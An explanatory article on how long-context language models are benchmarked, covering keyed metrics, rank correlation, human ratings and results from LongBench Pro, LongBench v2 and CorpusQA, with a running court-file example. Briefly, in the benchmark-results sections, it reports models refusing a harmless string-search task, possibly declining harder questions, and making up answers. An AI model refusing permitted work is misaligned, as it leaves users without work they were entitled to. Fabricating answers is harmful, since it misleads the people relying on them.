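# Evaluating Long-Context Language Models with Understanding and Generation Metrics

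## What a long-context test measures and how it is scored

Long-context language models are AI systems that take in a very long text, such as a novel, a code repository or a set of contracts, and write a reply to a question or instruction about it. They work on tokens, the basic units into which tokenization cuts a text (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the most tokens it accepts in one input. Context windows have grown fast, from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to a million and even ten million (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*).

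The size of a model's context window is how much text the model can accept, which doesn't show how well it uses that text. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested MiniMax-Text-01, which has a claimed window of four million tokens, and it scored 45.00 out of 100. GPT-4o, a 2024 model with a window of 128,000 tokens, scored 49.44 on the same questions, even though the longest documents did not fit in its window whole. Researchers build benchmarks to measure differences like this. A benchmark is a fixed set of documents and questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers.

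### One court file, three questions

Take a court file of 100 pages. A builder and a client are fighting over a late construction job, and each side has filed its own copy of the contract, with clauses that do not match. At 450 words a page the file has 45,000 words, or about 60,000 tokens. (The exact count depends on who is counting. Chen and colleagues use the tokenizer of the Qwen models, while Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, use that of Llama 2.)

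A tester might ask a model three questions about this file. On which of four dates, A to D, did the builder first give notice of the delay? Which clauses in the builder's copy conflict with which clauses in the client's? What happened in the case, in no more than 200 words?

*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) represents a test item of this sort as an input *I*, a context *C* and an answer *A*. *A* is usually short and *C* very long. The court file is *C* for all three questions, and only the question *I* and the answer *A* change. Each question needs a reference answer, usually written by people, against which a program or a grader scores the output. For the court file, the reference answers are a letter, a list of clause pairs and one or more summaries.

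Reference answers for long documents are hard to get right. Chen and colleagues compared ways of writing them and found that people working alone tended to leave out parts of the answer. Such omissions would be a problem for the clause list, because a model would lose marks for finding a conflict the lawyers missed. Chen and colleagues therefore had language models draft the answers and experts check them, then searched the outputs of five models for anything the reference answers lacked. In an audit of 300 items, 97.3 percent of the answers were fully correct.

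### From output to score

LongBench Pro's scoring covers all three questions, so it is a good example to follow step by step.

The model first receives the court file, the question and an instruction to write the word "Answer" in square brackets, followed by its answer with one element per line. If the file does not fit into the window, the testers cut out the middle. A model with a window of 32,000 tokens that keeps 8,000 free for its output would get 24,000 of the file's 60,000 tokens, or about the first twenty pages and the last twenty. If the notice of delay is on page 50, that model has to answer without it. Yen and colleagues cut the end of long documents instead, so different benchmarks may remove different facts from the same document.

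Next, a program searches for the marker and extracts the text that follows it. A model can lose marks at this step even if it gives the correct date, because the date may be buried in a paragraph of explanation where the program doesn't look. Yen and colleagues found that models sometimes write a long answer when the task needs a short one, and they included two worked examples in most of their prompts to reduce the problem.

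Then comes the score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

- For the date, the program compares letters. A match earns 1 and anything else 0, and the share of matches over many such questions is the accuracy.
- For the clauses, suppose the reference lists four conflicting pairs and the model names five, three of them correct. The program computes F1, which falls both when the model adds a wrong pair and when it misses a true one. Here F1 is 0.67.
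- For the summary, the program compares the output with three reference summaries in two ways: by shared wording (ROUGE-L) and by closeness of meaning (a measure called SemSim). It keeps the best value of each and averages them. If those are 0.32 and 0.80, the summary earns 0.56. The two best values can come from different references.

The last step is to average the three scores, which gives 0.74, or 74 on a leaderboard. Chen and colleagues average scores the same way over 1,500 items, and run each model three times to reduce the effect of chance.

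A score of 74 is much harder to interpret than to calculate. The 1 for the date may be a lucky guess, since guessing among four options earns 25 out of 100 on average (the chance level). The 0.56 for the summary may be respectable, since Chen and colleagues set the threshold for a correct summary at only 0.65 when they sort items by difficulty. The total also depends on the mix of items, so a benchmark with a different mix could rank the same models differently even if their outputs stayed the same. LongBench Pro has 60 items for each of its 25 tasks. Two of those tasks are summaries, which make up 8 percent of the total, while multiple-choice questions make up 16 percent and tasks scored with F1 make up 32 percent.

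Partial credit also has a large effect on scores. On the hardest items in LongBench Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, averaged 50.77, but it gave a completely correct answer at least once in three attempts on only 10.68 percent of those items. The lower figure would matter more to a lawyer who needs to find every conflicting clause.

### Understanding metrics and generation metrics

The scores above belong to two families. An understanding (or discriminative) metric checks an answer against a key, as accuracy does for the date and F1 for the clause pairs. A generation (or generative) metric scores free text or code that can be good in many forms. Examples include the summary score, human ratings, tests that run a piece of code, and grades from a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output).

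These names describe the scoring, not the kind of model. The two are easy to confuse because researchers also sort models in a similar way. Xiao and Zhu distinguish models that turn a text into numbers for a classifier to use from models that generate text. Long-context models always generate text, even if it is only the letter B.

A closed-ended task has a fixed set of correct answers, and an open-ended task has many acceptable ones. *L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) has seven closed-ended tasks and thirteen open-ended ones. It scores each closed-ended task out of 100, with every question worth the same. For the open-ended tasks, it uses human ratings from 1 to 5, judge models and word overlap.

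Whether listing conflicting clauses is scored against a key or treated as an open-ended task depends largely on the form of answer the tester asks for. Chen and colleagues give tasks of this kind a key and compute F1. An and colleagues class a related task, extracting key information from legal documents, as open-ended. Clause numbers are easy to check when the model lists one pair per line. If the tester asks for the same conflicts in full sentences, a key of clause numbers is no longer enough to judge the answer.

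The two families of metric also do not correspond to two separate abilities. A summary tests reading and writing together. A bad summary of the court file may come from a model that overlooked the judge's order on page 60, or from one that found the order but explained it badly, and we cannot tell which from a single score. Liu and colleagues instead divide the field into comprehension of long inputs and generation of long outputs. Under this division, a 200-word summary of the court file mainly tests comprehension, although it needs a generation metric. Conversely, one benchmark in their survey packs many questions into a single prompt so that the model writes a long output, which a program then scores for accuracy.

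### Checking whether two scores agree

Since many scores are available, researchers need to know whether two of them favour the same models. They use rank correlation, which measures how far two scores order the models alike, from -1 (exactly opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Here are five invented models:

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Summary score | Rank by accuracy | Rank by summary |
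|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 51 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 88 | 58 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 81 | 49 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 64 | 44 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rho starts from the difference *d* between a model's two ranks. With *n* models and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

Four models differ by one rank between the two scores, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's tau counts pairs of models. Of the ten possible pairs, eight have the same order under both scores and two (A with B, D with E) have opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

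The same data give a rho of 0.8 and a tau of 0.6, so a rho from one paper and a tau from another are not comparable. The two measures also respond differently when one model drops several places. If A instead came third on summaries, behind B and C, with D fourth and E fifth as on accuracy, tau would stay at 0.6 but rho would fall to 0.7.

Five models is also a very small sample. Eight of the 120 possible orders of five models give a rho of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated scores would agree this well about one time in fifteen. Rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so rho would be the same even if all the summary scores were within one point of each other.

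Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree on the same items, corrected for chance. Suppose a lawyer and a judge model each mark 100 sentences from summaries of the court file as supported or unsupported, and they agree on 90. If each marks 80 sentences as supported, they would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be, which gives (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. For summaries of novels, Yen and colleagues report kappas between people and their judge model of 0.91 on whether the reference supports what the summary says and 0.76 on whether the summary covers what the reference contains.

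### Why the early measures fell short

For years developers mostly relied on two cheap measures, perplexity and needle tests.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next token of a text. It equals *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens. The measure needs no questions or reference answers, which explains much of its appeal.

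Most words in a court file can be predicted from the sentence around them, so a model that has lost track of page 3 can still predict them well. Liu and colleagues cite three groups of researchers who found that the perplexity of different models on long texts did not correlate with their comprehension. They also cite later studies that found a correlation under narrower conditions. In one, perplexity correlated with performance among versions of Llama 2 7B that differed in how developers had extended the context window. In another, the correlation appeared once the researchers counted only the tokens that depend on the long context, as one would expect if tokens predictable from nearby words had hidden it. Perplexity may therefore still be useful for comparing variants of one model, but it is a poor substitute for asking a model about the clauses.

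A needle-in-a-haystack test asks a model to find one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text. In the court file, the needle might be a stray line giving the code to a safe. Yen and colleagues found that most models of the time scored near 100 or near 0, so the test did little to distinguish them. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, both from 2024, each scored 100 on the needle test, but when they had to answer questions and cite their sources, Llama scored 2.9 and GPT-4o scored 44.3. The needle test could also understate a model's ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 36.2 on it, but 59.7 at sorting passages by relevance, ahead of GPT-4o at 50.0. Across 35 models, the needle test's rank correlation with realistic tasks never exceeded 0.8.

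Harder versions of the needle test remain more useful, especially those that surround the needle with similar sentences. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses a test with eight needles, but only for one of the eight abilities it measures.

### The benchmarks that replaced them

Two more benchmarks matter here. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AcademicEval*, remove a part of a research paper, such as the abstract, and have the model write it from the rest, with the original as the reference answer. LooGLE, from 2023, contains questions and summaries that depend on widely separated parts of a document. Together with those above they make seven:

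| Benchmark | Makers | Input length | Tasks and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-Eval | An and colleagues, 2023 | 3,000 to 200,000 tokens | 20 closed-ended and open-ended tasks; exam marks, word overlap, judge models, human ratings |
| LongBench | Bai and colleagues, 2023 | 6,711 words on average in English | 21 datasets in English and Chinese; accuracy, F1, ROUGE-L, edit similarity for code |
| LooGLE | Li and colleagues, 2023 | about 20,000 tokens on average | Questions and summaries; automatic scores and judge models |
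| HELMET | Yen and colleagues, 2024 | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Seven categories of task; mostly checks against a key, with a judge model for summaries and some answers |
| AcademicEval | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | about 8,000 to 72,000 tokens | Four academic writing tasks; ROUGE-L, BERTScore, judge models |
| LongBench Pro | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 8,000 to 256,000 tokens | 25 tasks in English and Chinese; accuracy, F1 and others, with a similarity score for summaries |
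| ATLAS | Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 8,000 to 1 million tokens | Eight abilities; checks against a key, and working patches for code |

The two newest benchmarks differ on whether to score summaries of the court file. Huang and colleagues leave open-ended summaries out because they consider word overlap a weak measure of quality, and using a judge model would tie the results to one version of that model. Their total therefore does not measure whether a model can summarize the case. Chen and colleagues include summaries and average their scores with the others, so a model that summarizes badly can compensate with good scores on clause lists and dates. Choosing between these policies, or finding a better one, requires working out first what each score measures, and then whether the scores can be combined without hiding the failure that a particular reader most needs to know about.

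## Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for answers that have a key

An answer key makes grading easy because a short program can compare each answer with it. The program still needs a rule for scoring partly correct answers, and metrics that use a key differ mainly in that rule.

### The formulas

Exact match scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of these scores, or the fraction of questions answered correctly. It works well when the answer is a letter, but badly when people can write the same answer in several ways. For example, if the reference answer is "48,500" and the model writes "The builder claims 48,500 euros in total", exact match scores it 0.

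Substring match gives 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the output, so the sentence about the builder's claim would score 1. Chen and colleagues use it in LongBench Pro for tasks with a single answer that the model has to work out and can't copy from the document, such as a total computed from a table.

Lists need partial credit. Let *k* be the number of items in the key, *m* the number of items the model lists, and *c* the number of listed items that are in the key. Then

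precision = *c* / *m*,

recall = *c* / *k*,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*c* / (*m* + *k*).

Suppose five clauses in the builder's copy of a contract conflict with the client's copy. A model lists eight clauses, and four of them are right. Its precision is 4/8 = 0.50, its recall is 4/5 = 0.80, and its F1 is 8/13, or 0.62. Its exact-match score is 0, the same as for a model that found nothing.

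F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. This matters for long documents because a model could list so many items. If 5 of the contract's 100 clauses are correct answers and the model lists all 100, recall is 1 and precision is 0.05. The ordinary average for this useless answer would be 0.53, while F1 is 0.10.

F1 hides which kind of mistake the model made. A model that lists fifteen clauses, including all five correct ones, has an F1 of 0.50. So does a model that lists three clauses and gets two right. A lawyer can check the fifteen and strike out ten, but can't tell from the shorter list that three conflicts are missing. Testers should therefore publish precision and recall alongside F1.

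Testers should also say how they average F1 across questions. Suppose a model finds the only conflict in one file (F1 of 1). In another file with twenty conflicts, it lists twenty clauses, four of them right (F1 of 0.20). The average over the two questions is 0.60. If the tester pools all the items first, then *c* is 5, *m* and *k* are both 21, and F1 is 0.24. Pooling gives more weight to questions with long keys, which long documents tend to produce. Chen and colleagues average over questions.

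"F1" can refer to three different computations, so the F1 scores in two papers may not be comparable. Set-level F1 is computed over the items in a list, token-level F1 over the words that an answer shares with its reference, and claim-level F1 over factual statements that a grader has checked. If the key is "clause 12, clause 14" and the model writes "clause 12, clause 15", set-level F1 is 0.50, but token-level F1 is 0.75 because three of the four words match.

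### Scores for order

Some questions about the court file ask for an order, such as the sequence in which five events happened. Pairwise accuracy counts pairs:

pairwise accuracy = pairs in the right order / all pairs.

Five events make ten pairs. If the model puts the last event first and keeps the other four in order, four pairs are wrong and the pairwise accuracy is 0.60. Pairwise accuracy is a rescaled Kendall's tau (tau = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1), and a random order scores 0.50 on average.

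NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) suits search, where the model should return the most relevant passages first. In its usual form, each passage has a relevance *r*, and a passage in position *i* contributes *r* / log₂(*i* + 1), so later positions count for less. NDCG@*k* adds up the first *k* positions and divides by the total for the best possible order. Suppose three passages about the delay have relevance 3, 2 and 1. The best order totals 4.76. A model that returns them in reverse order totals 3.76, which gives it an NDCG of 0.79 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.

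Chen and colleagues match these metrics to their tasks as follows:

| Metric | Question it suits | Tasks in LongBench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Which of four dates is right? | Questions on facts; memory of a dialogue |
| Substring match | What do the claims add up to? | Calculation, tracking a changing state, inferring a rule, category proportions |
| Set-level F1 | Which clauses conflict? | Citations, contradictions and violations, changes between versions, members of a category |
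| Pairwise accuracy | In what order did things happen? | Timelines, causal chains, ranking words by frequency |
| NDCG@*k* | Which passages bear most on the delay? | Retrieval and ranking |

Matching the metric to each task is sensible, but it makes comparisons between tasks risky. Chen and colleagues report average scores above 80 for retrieval and for ordering, against 57.72 for clustering and aggregation, and conclude that models find information much better than they combine it. They may well be right, but some of the gap probably comes from the metrics. A random order scores 50 on the ordering tasks, and NDCG can give high scores to badly ordered results, while a random guess at a computed total scores almost nothing.

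### Exam marks and multiple choice

L-Eval marks its closed-ended tasks like an exam. One task has 172 questions about online lectures, so each is worth 100/172, or 0.58 points. To make this task harder, An and colleagues included questions with several correct options. A model that fails to select all of them gets a quarter of the points. If the right options are A, B and C, the rules compare like this:

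| Model's answer | Exact match | L-Eval | Set-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Unlike F1, L-Eval's rule scores an answer that misses one option the same as an answer that misses two. But it makes full marks hard to get by guessing. Four options allow fifteen non-empty selections, so a random selection has a one in fifteen chance of being completely right.

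The L-Eval average also weights every task equally, however many questions it has. One task has 64 true-or-false questions about science fiction and another has 269 questions from an English test, so one science fiction answer moves the average about four times as much as one English test answer.

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) used only multiple-choice questions in *LongBench v2*. Each of the 503 questions has four options and one right answer, and the documents range from 8,000 to two million words. The researchers considered F1 and ROUGE unreliable, and judge models costly and possibly biased. Their objection to F1 is based on research about metrics for generated text, so it applies much more to token-level F1 than to F1 over a list of clauses.

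Good multiple-choice questions about long documents are expensive to write. Bai and colleagues had 97 people write questions about documents they had read or used themselves. Three language models then answered each question, and if all three were right, the writer had to make it harder. The writer also had to revise any question that a human expert answered correctly within three minutes. The whole set cost about 100,000 yuan. In a final check of 70 questions, 68 were completely correct.

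Because this filtering removed the easy questions, 50 percent accuracy on LongBench v2 doesn't mean that a model understands half of what it reads. The filtering is also unfair to the three models used for it, since at least one of them answered each remaining question incorrectly. GPT-4o mini was one of the three, so its score of 29.3 percent is lower than it would be on questions chosen without it.

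Random guessing scores 25 percent, but always answering C scores about 30 percent because C is the correct answer to that share of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, scored 30.0 percent, the same as always answering C.

The best-known result from LongBench v2 is that o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model, scored higher than human experts, with 57.7 percent against 53.7 percent. The experts had fifteen minutes per question, after which they could answer "I don't know", which they did on 8 percent of the questions. In an appendix, Bai and colleagues credit unanswered questions at the rate expected from guessing, which changes the scores to 57.9 and 55.7 percent. With 503 questions, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about four points in either direction, so the results suggest that o1-preview did about as well as experts working under a time limit.

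### How long inputs distort keyed scores

The first problem is truncation. Suppose the testers have to cut the court file to fit a model's window, and the cut removes two of the five conflicting clauses. A model that reads the rest perfectly will list only the other three, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.75. High precision with low recall on documents longer than the window therefore suggests that truncation caused the missed answers.

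Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model saw the whole document. LongBench v2 has 108 questions on documents of more than 128,000 words. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 96,000 words, so models with that window missed at least a quarter of each document. Yet o1-preview scored 58.1 percent on these questions, compared with 53.5 percent on those about documents of 32,000 to 128,000 words. Bai and colleagues explain that the longer documents come with a different mix of tasks, so these scores can't be used to measure the effect of length. Fitting more text into the window doesn't always help. Qwen2.5 scored 4.1 points higher when given only the most relevant passages, 32,000 tokens in all, than when given up to 128,000 tokens of the document.

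A model may also know the answer without reading. Novels, well-known papers and public code are likely to be in its training data. The simplest check is to ask the questions again without the document. Bai and colleagues did this for five models from 2024, and here are three of them:

| Model | All tasks, with document | All tasks, without | Single-document questions, with | Single-document questions, without |
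|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1 | 33.1 | 48.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.4 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 30.2 | 26.2 | 30.9 | 30.9 |

On questions about a single document, GPT-4o gained less than nine points when given the document, and GLM-4-9B gained nothing. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the texts in training. The wording of the options may also have made some answers easy to guess, and the no-document scores can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. In either case, GPT-4o's score of 48.6 overstates how much it learned from reading the document.

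Test makers have tried to prevent this by changing the documents. An and colleagues renamed the functions in a well-known Python library before asking what a program would print. For their science-fiction task, they chose questions whose answers in the story mostly contradict the real world. They asked each question twice, once about the story and once about reality, and averaged the results, because some models had scored well on the story questions by making things up. In *XL²Bench*, Ni, Cai and colleagues (2024) translated novels between Chinese and English, replaced names, places and dates, and added other texts. They took the lower scores on the altered novels as evidence that the changes work. The scores might also have dropped because machine translation made the novels harder to follow, so a no-document score is still worth reporting.

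Accuracy also falls when a model's answer can't be read. On LongBench v2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no readable choice on 14.9 percent of the questions when asked to reason step by step. It scored 46.7 percent, while a November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 51.4. Counting only the questions each model answered readably, Claude got about 55 percent right and GPT-4o about 52. Claude may have declined the harder questions, so this doesn't prove that it read better. Bai and colleagues say that invalid answers do not affect their conclusions, which is reasonable for the overall results but not for comparisons between models with close scores, like these two. The rate of unreadable answers should be reported beside the accuracy.

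Substring match has the opposite weakness, because it can reward an answer that lists several candidates without choosing one. If the builder gave notice on 14 March and the model writes "The notice is dated 3 March, 14 March or 2 April", the output contains the right date and earns full marks. A long document contains many such candidates, and a model that writes out its reasoning may mention most of them. Short numbers can also match by accident, since "12" appears in "2012". Chen and colleagues reduce the risk by scoring only the text after the answer marker, and by using F1 where an answer may have several parts. Limiting the answer's length would reduce it further.

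### What happens as inputs get longer

To see the effect of length, testers need the same kind of question at every length. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a test, *CorpusQA*, from collections of company reports and documents about education and real estate. A typical question asks which companies have higher basic than diluted earnings per share. To write the key, they extracted the figures from each document into a table, using a vote among three language models, and then ran a database query on the table. The tested model receives only the original documents.

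Lu and colleagues use a judge model to decide whether an answer means the same as the key, because the answers include numbers and names that people write in different ways. The score is still accuracy against the key, but it also depends on the judge model.

These are their results for models from 2025, as percentages:

| System | 128,000 tokens | 1 million | 4 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
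| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading everything | 80.19 | 50.73 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading everything | 77.81 | 37.31 | | |
| MiniMax-M1, reading everything | 71.02 | 11.63 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, taking notes part by part | 67.58 | 44.95 | 22.14 | 11.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search tool | 55.85 | 17.38 | 2.43 | 1.20 |

The search tool passes only selected passages to the model. At the two largest sizes, it often returned fewer passages than there were documents, which made a correct answer impossible. The three models that read everything scored within ten points of each other at 128,000 tokens but were 39 points apart at a million, so a test at the shorter length would have been little help in deciding which one to trust with a large archive.

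All-or-nothing accuracy penalizes long lists heavily, so the drop in the first row doesn't establish that Gemini reads a report less carefully when there are many others around it. Every document has at least 10,240 tokens, so an average input in the smallest set holds at most nine documents, and one in the million-token set holds up to 88. If a model reads each document correctly 98 percent of the time and any mistake makes the answer wrong, it will get 0.98⁹, or 83 percent, of the questions right with nine documents and 0.98⁸⁸, or 17 percent, with 88, even though it reads each document equally well in both cases. Accuracy on real questions would fall less, since many misreadings would not change which companies qualify. Set-level F1 over the companies would show how much of the drop comes from the scoring.

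### What happens as questions get harder

Length may not be the main obstacle for strong models. On LongBench Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.50 on documents of about 8,000 tokens and 71.77 on documents of about 256,000. Chen and colleagues also found that models lost between 7 and 11 points when a question required combining evidence from the whole document instead of one part. They report a much larger drop from easy to extreme items, but this partly follows from their definition of an extreme item as one that at most one of five top models, including Gemini, could answer.

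Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, avoid the circularity by fixing the difficulty in advance. Their basic task gives the model a list of random letter strings, about 128,000 tokens long, and asks for the one place where five neighbouring strings are in alphabetical order. A program can write the list and check the answer. They then change one thing at a time. Here is the percentage of correct answers for three models at their high reasoning settings, with 100 lists for each version of the task:

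| Version of the task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five sorted strings | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest sorted run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the five among eight scattered near-misses | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, with the near-misses grouped around the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |

A near-miss is a run of five with a single pair swapped. Scattering eight of them through a list of random strings, without changing the input's length, cut Opus's score from 97 percent to 1 percent. A similar case for a lawyer would be a contract full of clauses that almost conflict. The effect was much weaker in lists made from the words of real documents, where near-misses lowered Opus's score from 61 percent to 49 percent and left GPT-5.4's at 36 percent. The near-total failure was therefore specific to random strings, and we shouldn't expect it in ordinary text.

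Inputs with the same token count can also differ in difficulty. When Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, 128,000 tokens held 60,000 strings instead of 26,000, and GPT-5.4's score dropped from 92 percent to 10 percent.

That 92 is GPT-5.4's score on the basic task with a limit of 128,000 output tokens. The table shows only 62 for the same task because its scores come from a limit of 16,000 output tokens, reasoning included. Running out of tokens was the main cause of failure across models. Refusals also caused failures. On an easier version, where each string only had to contain certain letters, Opus scored 87 percent, and all of its failures were refusals. Keyed accuracy gives a refusal, an unfinished answer and a wrong answer the same 0, although each calls for a different remedy.

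### The tests that developers report

The long-context scores that developers publish when they release a model often come from keyed tests. One example is OpenAI's eight-needle version of a task called MRCR. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent on inputs of 512,000 to a million, according to the software and AI blogger Simon Willison. As Jain and Velingker describe MRCR, the model receives a long conversation in which a user has asked for many essays and poems, and has to reproduce the one that answered a particular request. The output can be a whole poem, but the test is keyed because the right text is already in the conversation.

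Anthropic has used GraphWalks, which gives the model a long list of connections between points and asks it to trace paths through them. The answer is a set of points, so the score is set-level F1. Agentpedia, a website about AI models, reports these figures for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8:

| Model | Tracing outward step by step, 256,000 tokens | The same, 1 million tokens |
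|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |

Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on a simpler GraphWalks task, which asks only for the points that lead directly to a given point. So in mid-2026, length was not a major obstacle to looking things up, but it still lowered a strong model's score by about twelve points when each step depended on the one before.

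These scores do not apply to later models. On its page *GPT-6 Astra*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis already recommends GPT-6.2 Astra instead. MRCR and GraphWalks also do not test whether a model that can navigate a million tokens can write a reliable summary of them.

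## Human ratings of answers about long documents

A summary of a court file has no answer key. Two good summaries may share few words, and a bad one may read well, so researchers ask people who know the file to rate the summary. Developers of automatic metrics also depend on human ratings. They collect them for a few hundred answers, score the same answers with their metric, and report how well the two sets of scores correlate. If the human ratings are poor, even a high correlation is weak evidence that the metric works.

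*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. By its count, the share of papers on generating long texts that used human raters fell from 61 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025. Researchers also increasingly use people to check judge models, which makes the quality of the remaining ratings more important.

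The main obstacle to human rating is the time it takes to read the document. At 250 words a minute, a rater needs three hours to read the 45,000-word court file before judging a 200-word summary of it. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73 percent had no human evaluation of the summaries. Of the 44 that did, only 12 reported how much their raters agreed.

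### Scales, pairs and verdicts

Raters using a scale see the document, the answer and a scoring guide. In the guide from *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026), a 5 means the document explicitly supports every claim. A 4 allows very minor inferences, a 3 allows some unsupported claims, and a 2 allows several significant unsupported claims. The answer's final score is the average of its raters' scores.

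Researchers often report agreement on a rating scale as an intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from the answers rather than the raters. Suppose a lenient lawyer gives four summaries 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a strict one gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. They put the summaries in the same order, but the strict lawyer's marks are always one point lower. The ICC is 1 if it ignores this difference and 0.77 if it counts the difference as disagreement. The 0.77 is the reliability of a single lawyer's marks; the equivalent figure for the average of the two lawyers' marks is 0.87.

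An ICC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes a single rater or the average of several. The *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.76 for averaged readability ratings of long texts. Two people rated each text from 0 to 10, and a third joined if they differed substantially. With two raters, this corresponds to about 0.61 for a single rater. In *LongCrafter* (2026), five experts rated each of 500 long-context items, with an ICC of 0.87 for response quality. If that figure also describes the average, the ICC for a single expert would be about 0.57.

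In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers without the models' names and picks the better one. Many leaderboards convert the resulting win rates into Elo points. A model that wins 60 percent of its comparisons is about 70 points ahead of its opponents. Agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice, which would be 50 percent by chance. People make relative judgments more consistently than absolute ones (*LitReview Arena*, 2026), and a strict rater is strict with both answers. But a preference doesn't show whether either answer is accurate.

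It may also be unclear why raters preferred one answer to another. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had four experienced proofreaders compare 100 pairs of book summaries that GPT-4 had written by two methods. One method won on detail by 83 to 11 and lost on structure by 35 to 59. Overall it lost by 44 to 54, a gap that two equally good methods would produce about one time in three. Some raters cared more about detail than coherence.

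For true-or-false verdicts, someone splits the answer into short claims, such as "The builder gave notice on 14 March". The rater marks each claim as supported by the document or not, often with a quotation as evidence, and the score is the share of supported claims. Researchers measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa and among more with Fleiss' kappa. Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, works for both verdicts and rating scales. In *MMLongCite* (2025), three people checked 160 answers about long inputs with images, including whether the citations supported the answers, and alpha was above 0.83.

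Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every claim is true. Suppose two lawyers each mark 95 of 100 claims as supported and agree on 92. We would expect them to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. *MARCH* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, attributes a low kappa to this effect and treats its raters as consistent because they nearly always chose the same label. That is fair if we only want an average score. But the two lawyers flagged five claims each and had only one in common, so the low kappa matters if we want to find the errors.

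### One mark for the whole or a verdict on each part

Strictly speaking, a summary with one false sentence is not faithful to its source, but raters who give one verdict on the whole summary often don't apply that rule. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five judge models check every sentence in four collections of summaries with such verdicts. If raters followed the strict rule, their verdicts should track the worst sentence in each summary. In two collections, the verdicts tracked the average sentence better with all five judge models, and in the other two they did so with three of the five.

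Judge models make mistakes, so a person reviewed sentences that all five judge models had rejected in summaries that human raters had called faithful. Of 78 such sentences, 61 were unsupported. Most of these summaries had only two to eight sentences. Raters would probably miss more unsupported sentences in a summary of the court file, where they have far more text to search.

Krishna and colleagues had already tested the obvious remedy, which is to ask about smaller pieces. They used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers, some by models and some by people. One group of raters marked each summary as a whole. (For the stories, these marks came from *SQuALITY* (2022), the dataset that supplied them.) Another group gave a verdict on each clause, and the share of supported clauses became the score. Three people rated each summary under each method. The table shows the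 average standard deviation between raters of the same summary, on a 100-point scale:

| Summaries | One mark for the whole | Verdicts on clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with copying from the source limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this improvement comes from how the scores are calculated. In a summary with thirty clauses, changing two verdicts moves the score by less than seven points, while one step on a five-point scale moves it by at least twenty. The two methods also had different raters, but two of the three people who rated whole summaries of the biomedical papers had doctorates in biomedical fields, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain why their scores varied more.

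Both methods ranked the summarizers in the same order, but on the biomedical papers the narrower spread reduced the uncertainty in the correlation between human scores and automatic metrics from 0.35 to 0.15. Researchers evaluating an automatic metric should therefore collect human judgments on clauses or claims.

### Finding people who have read the document

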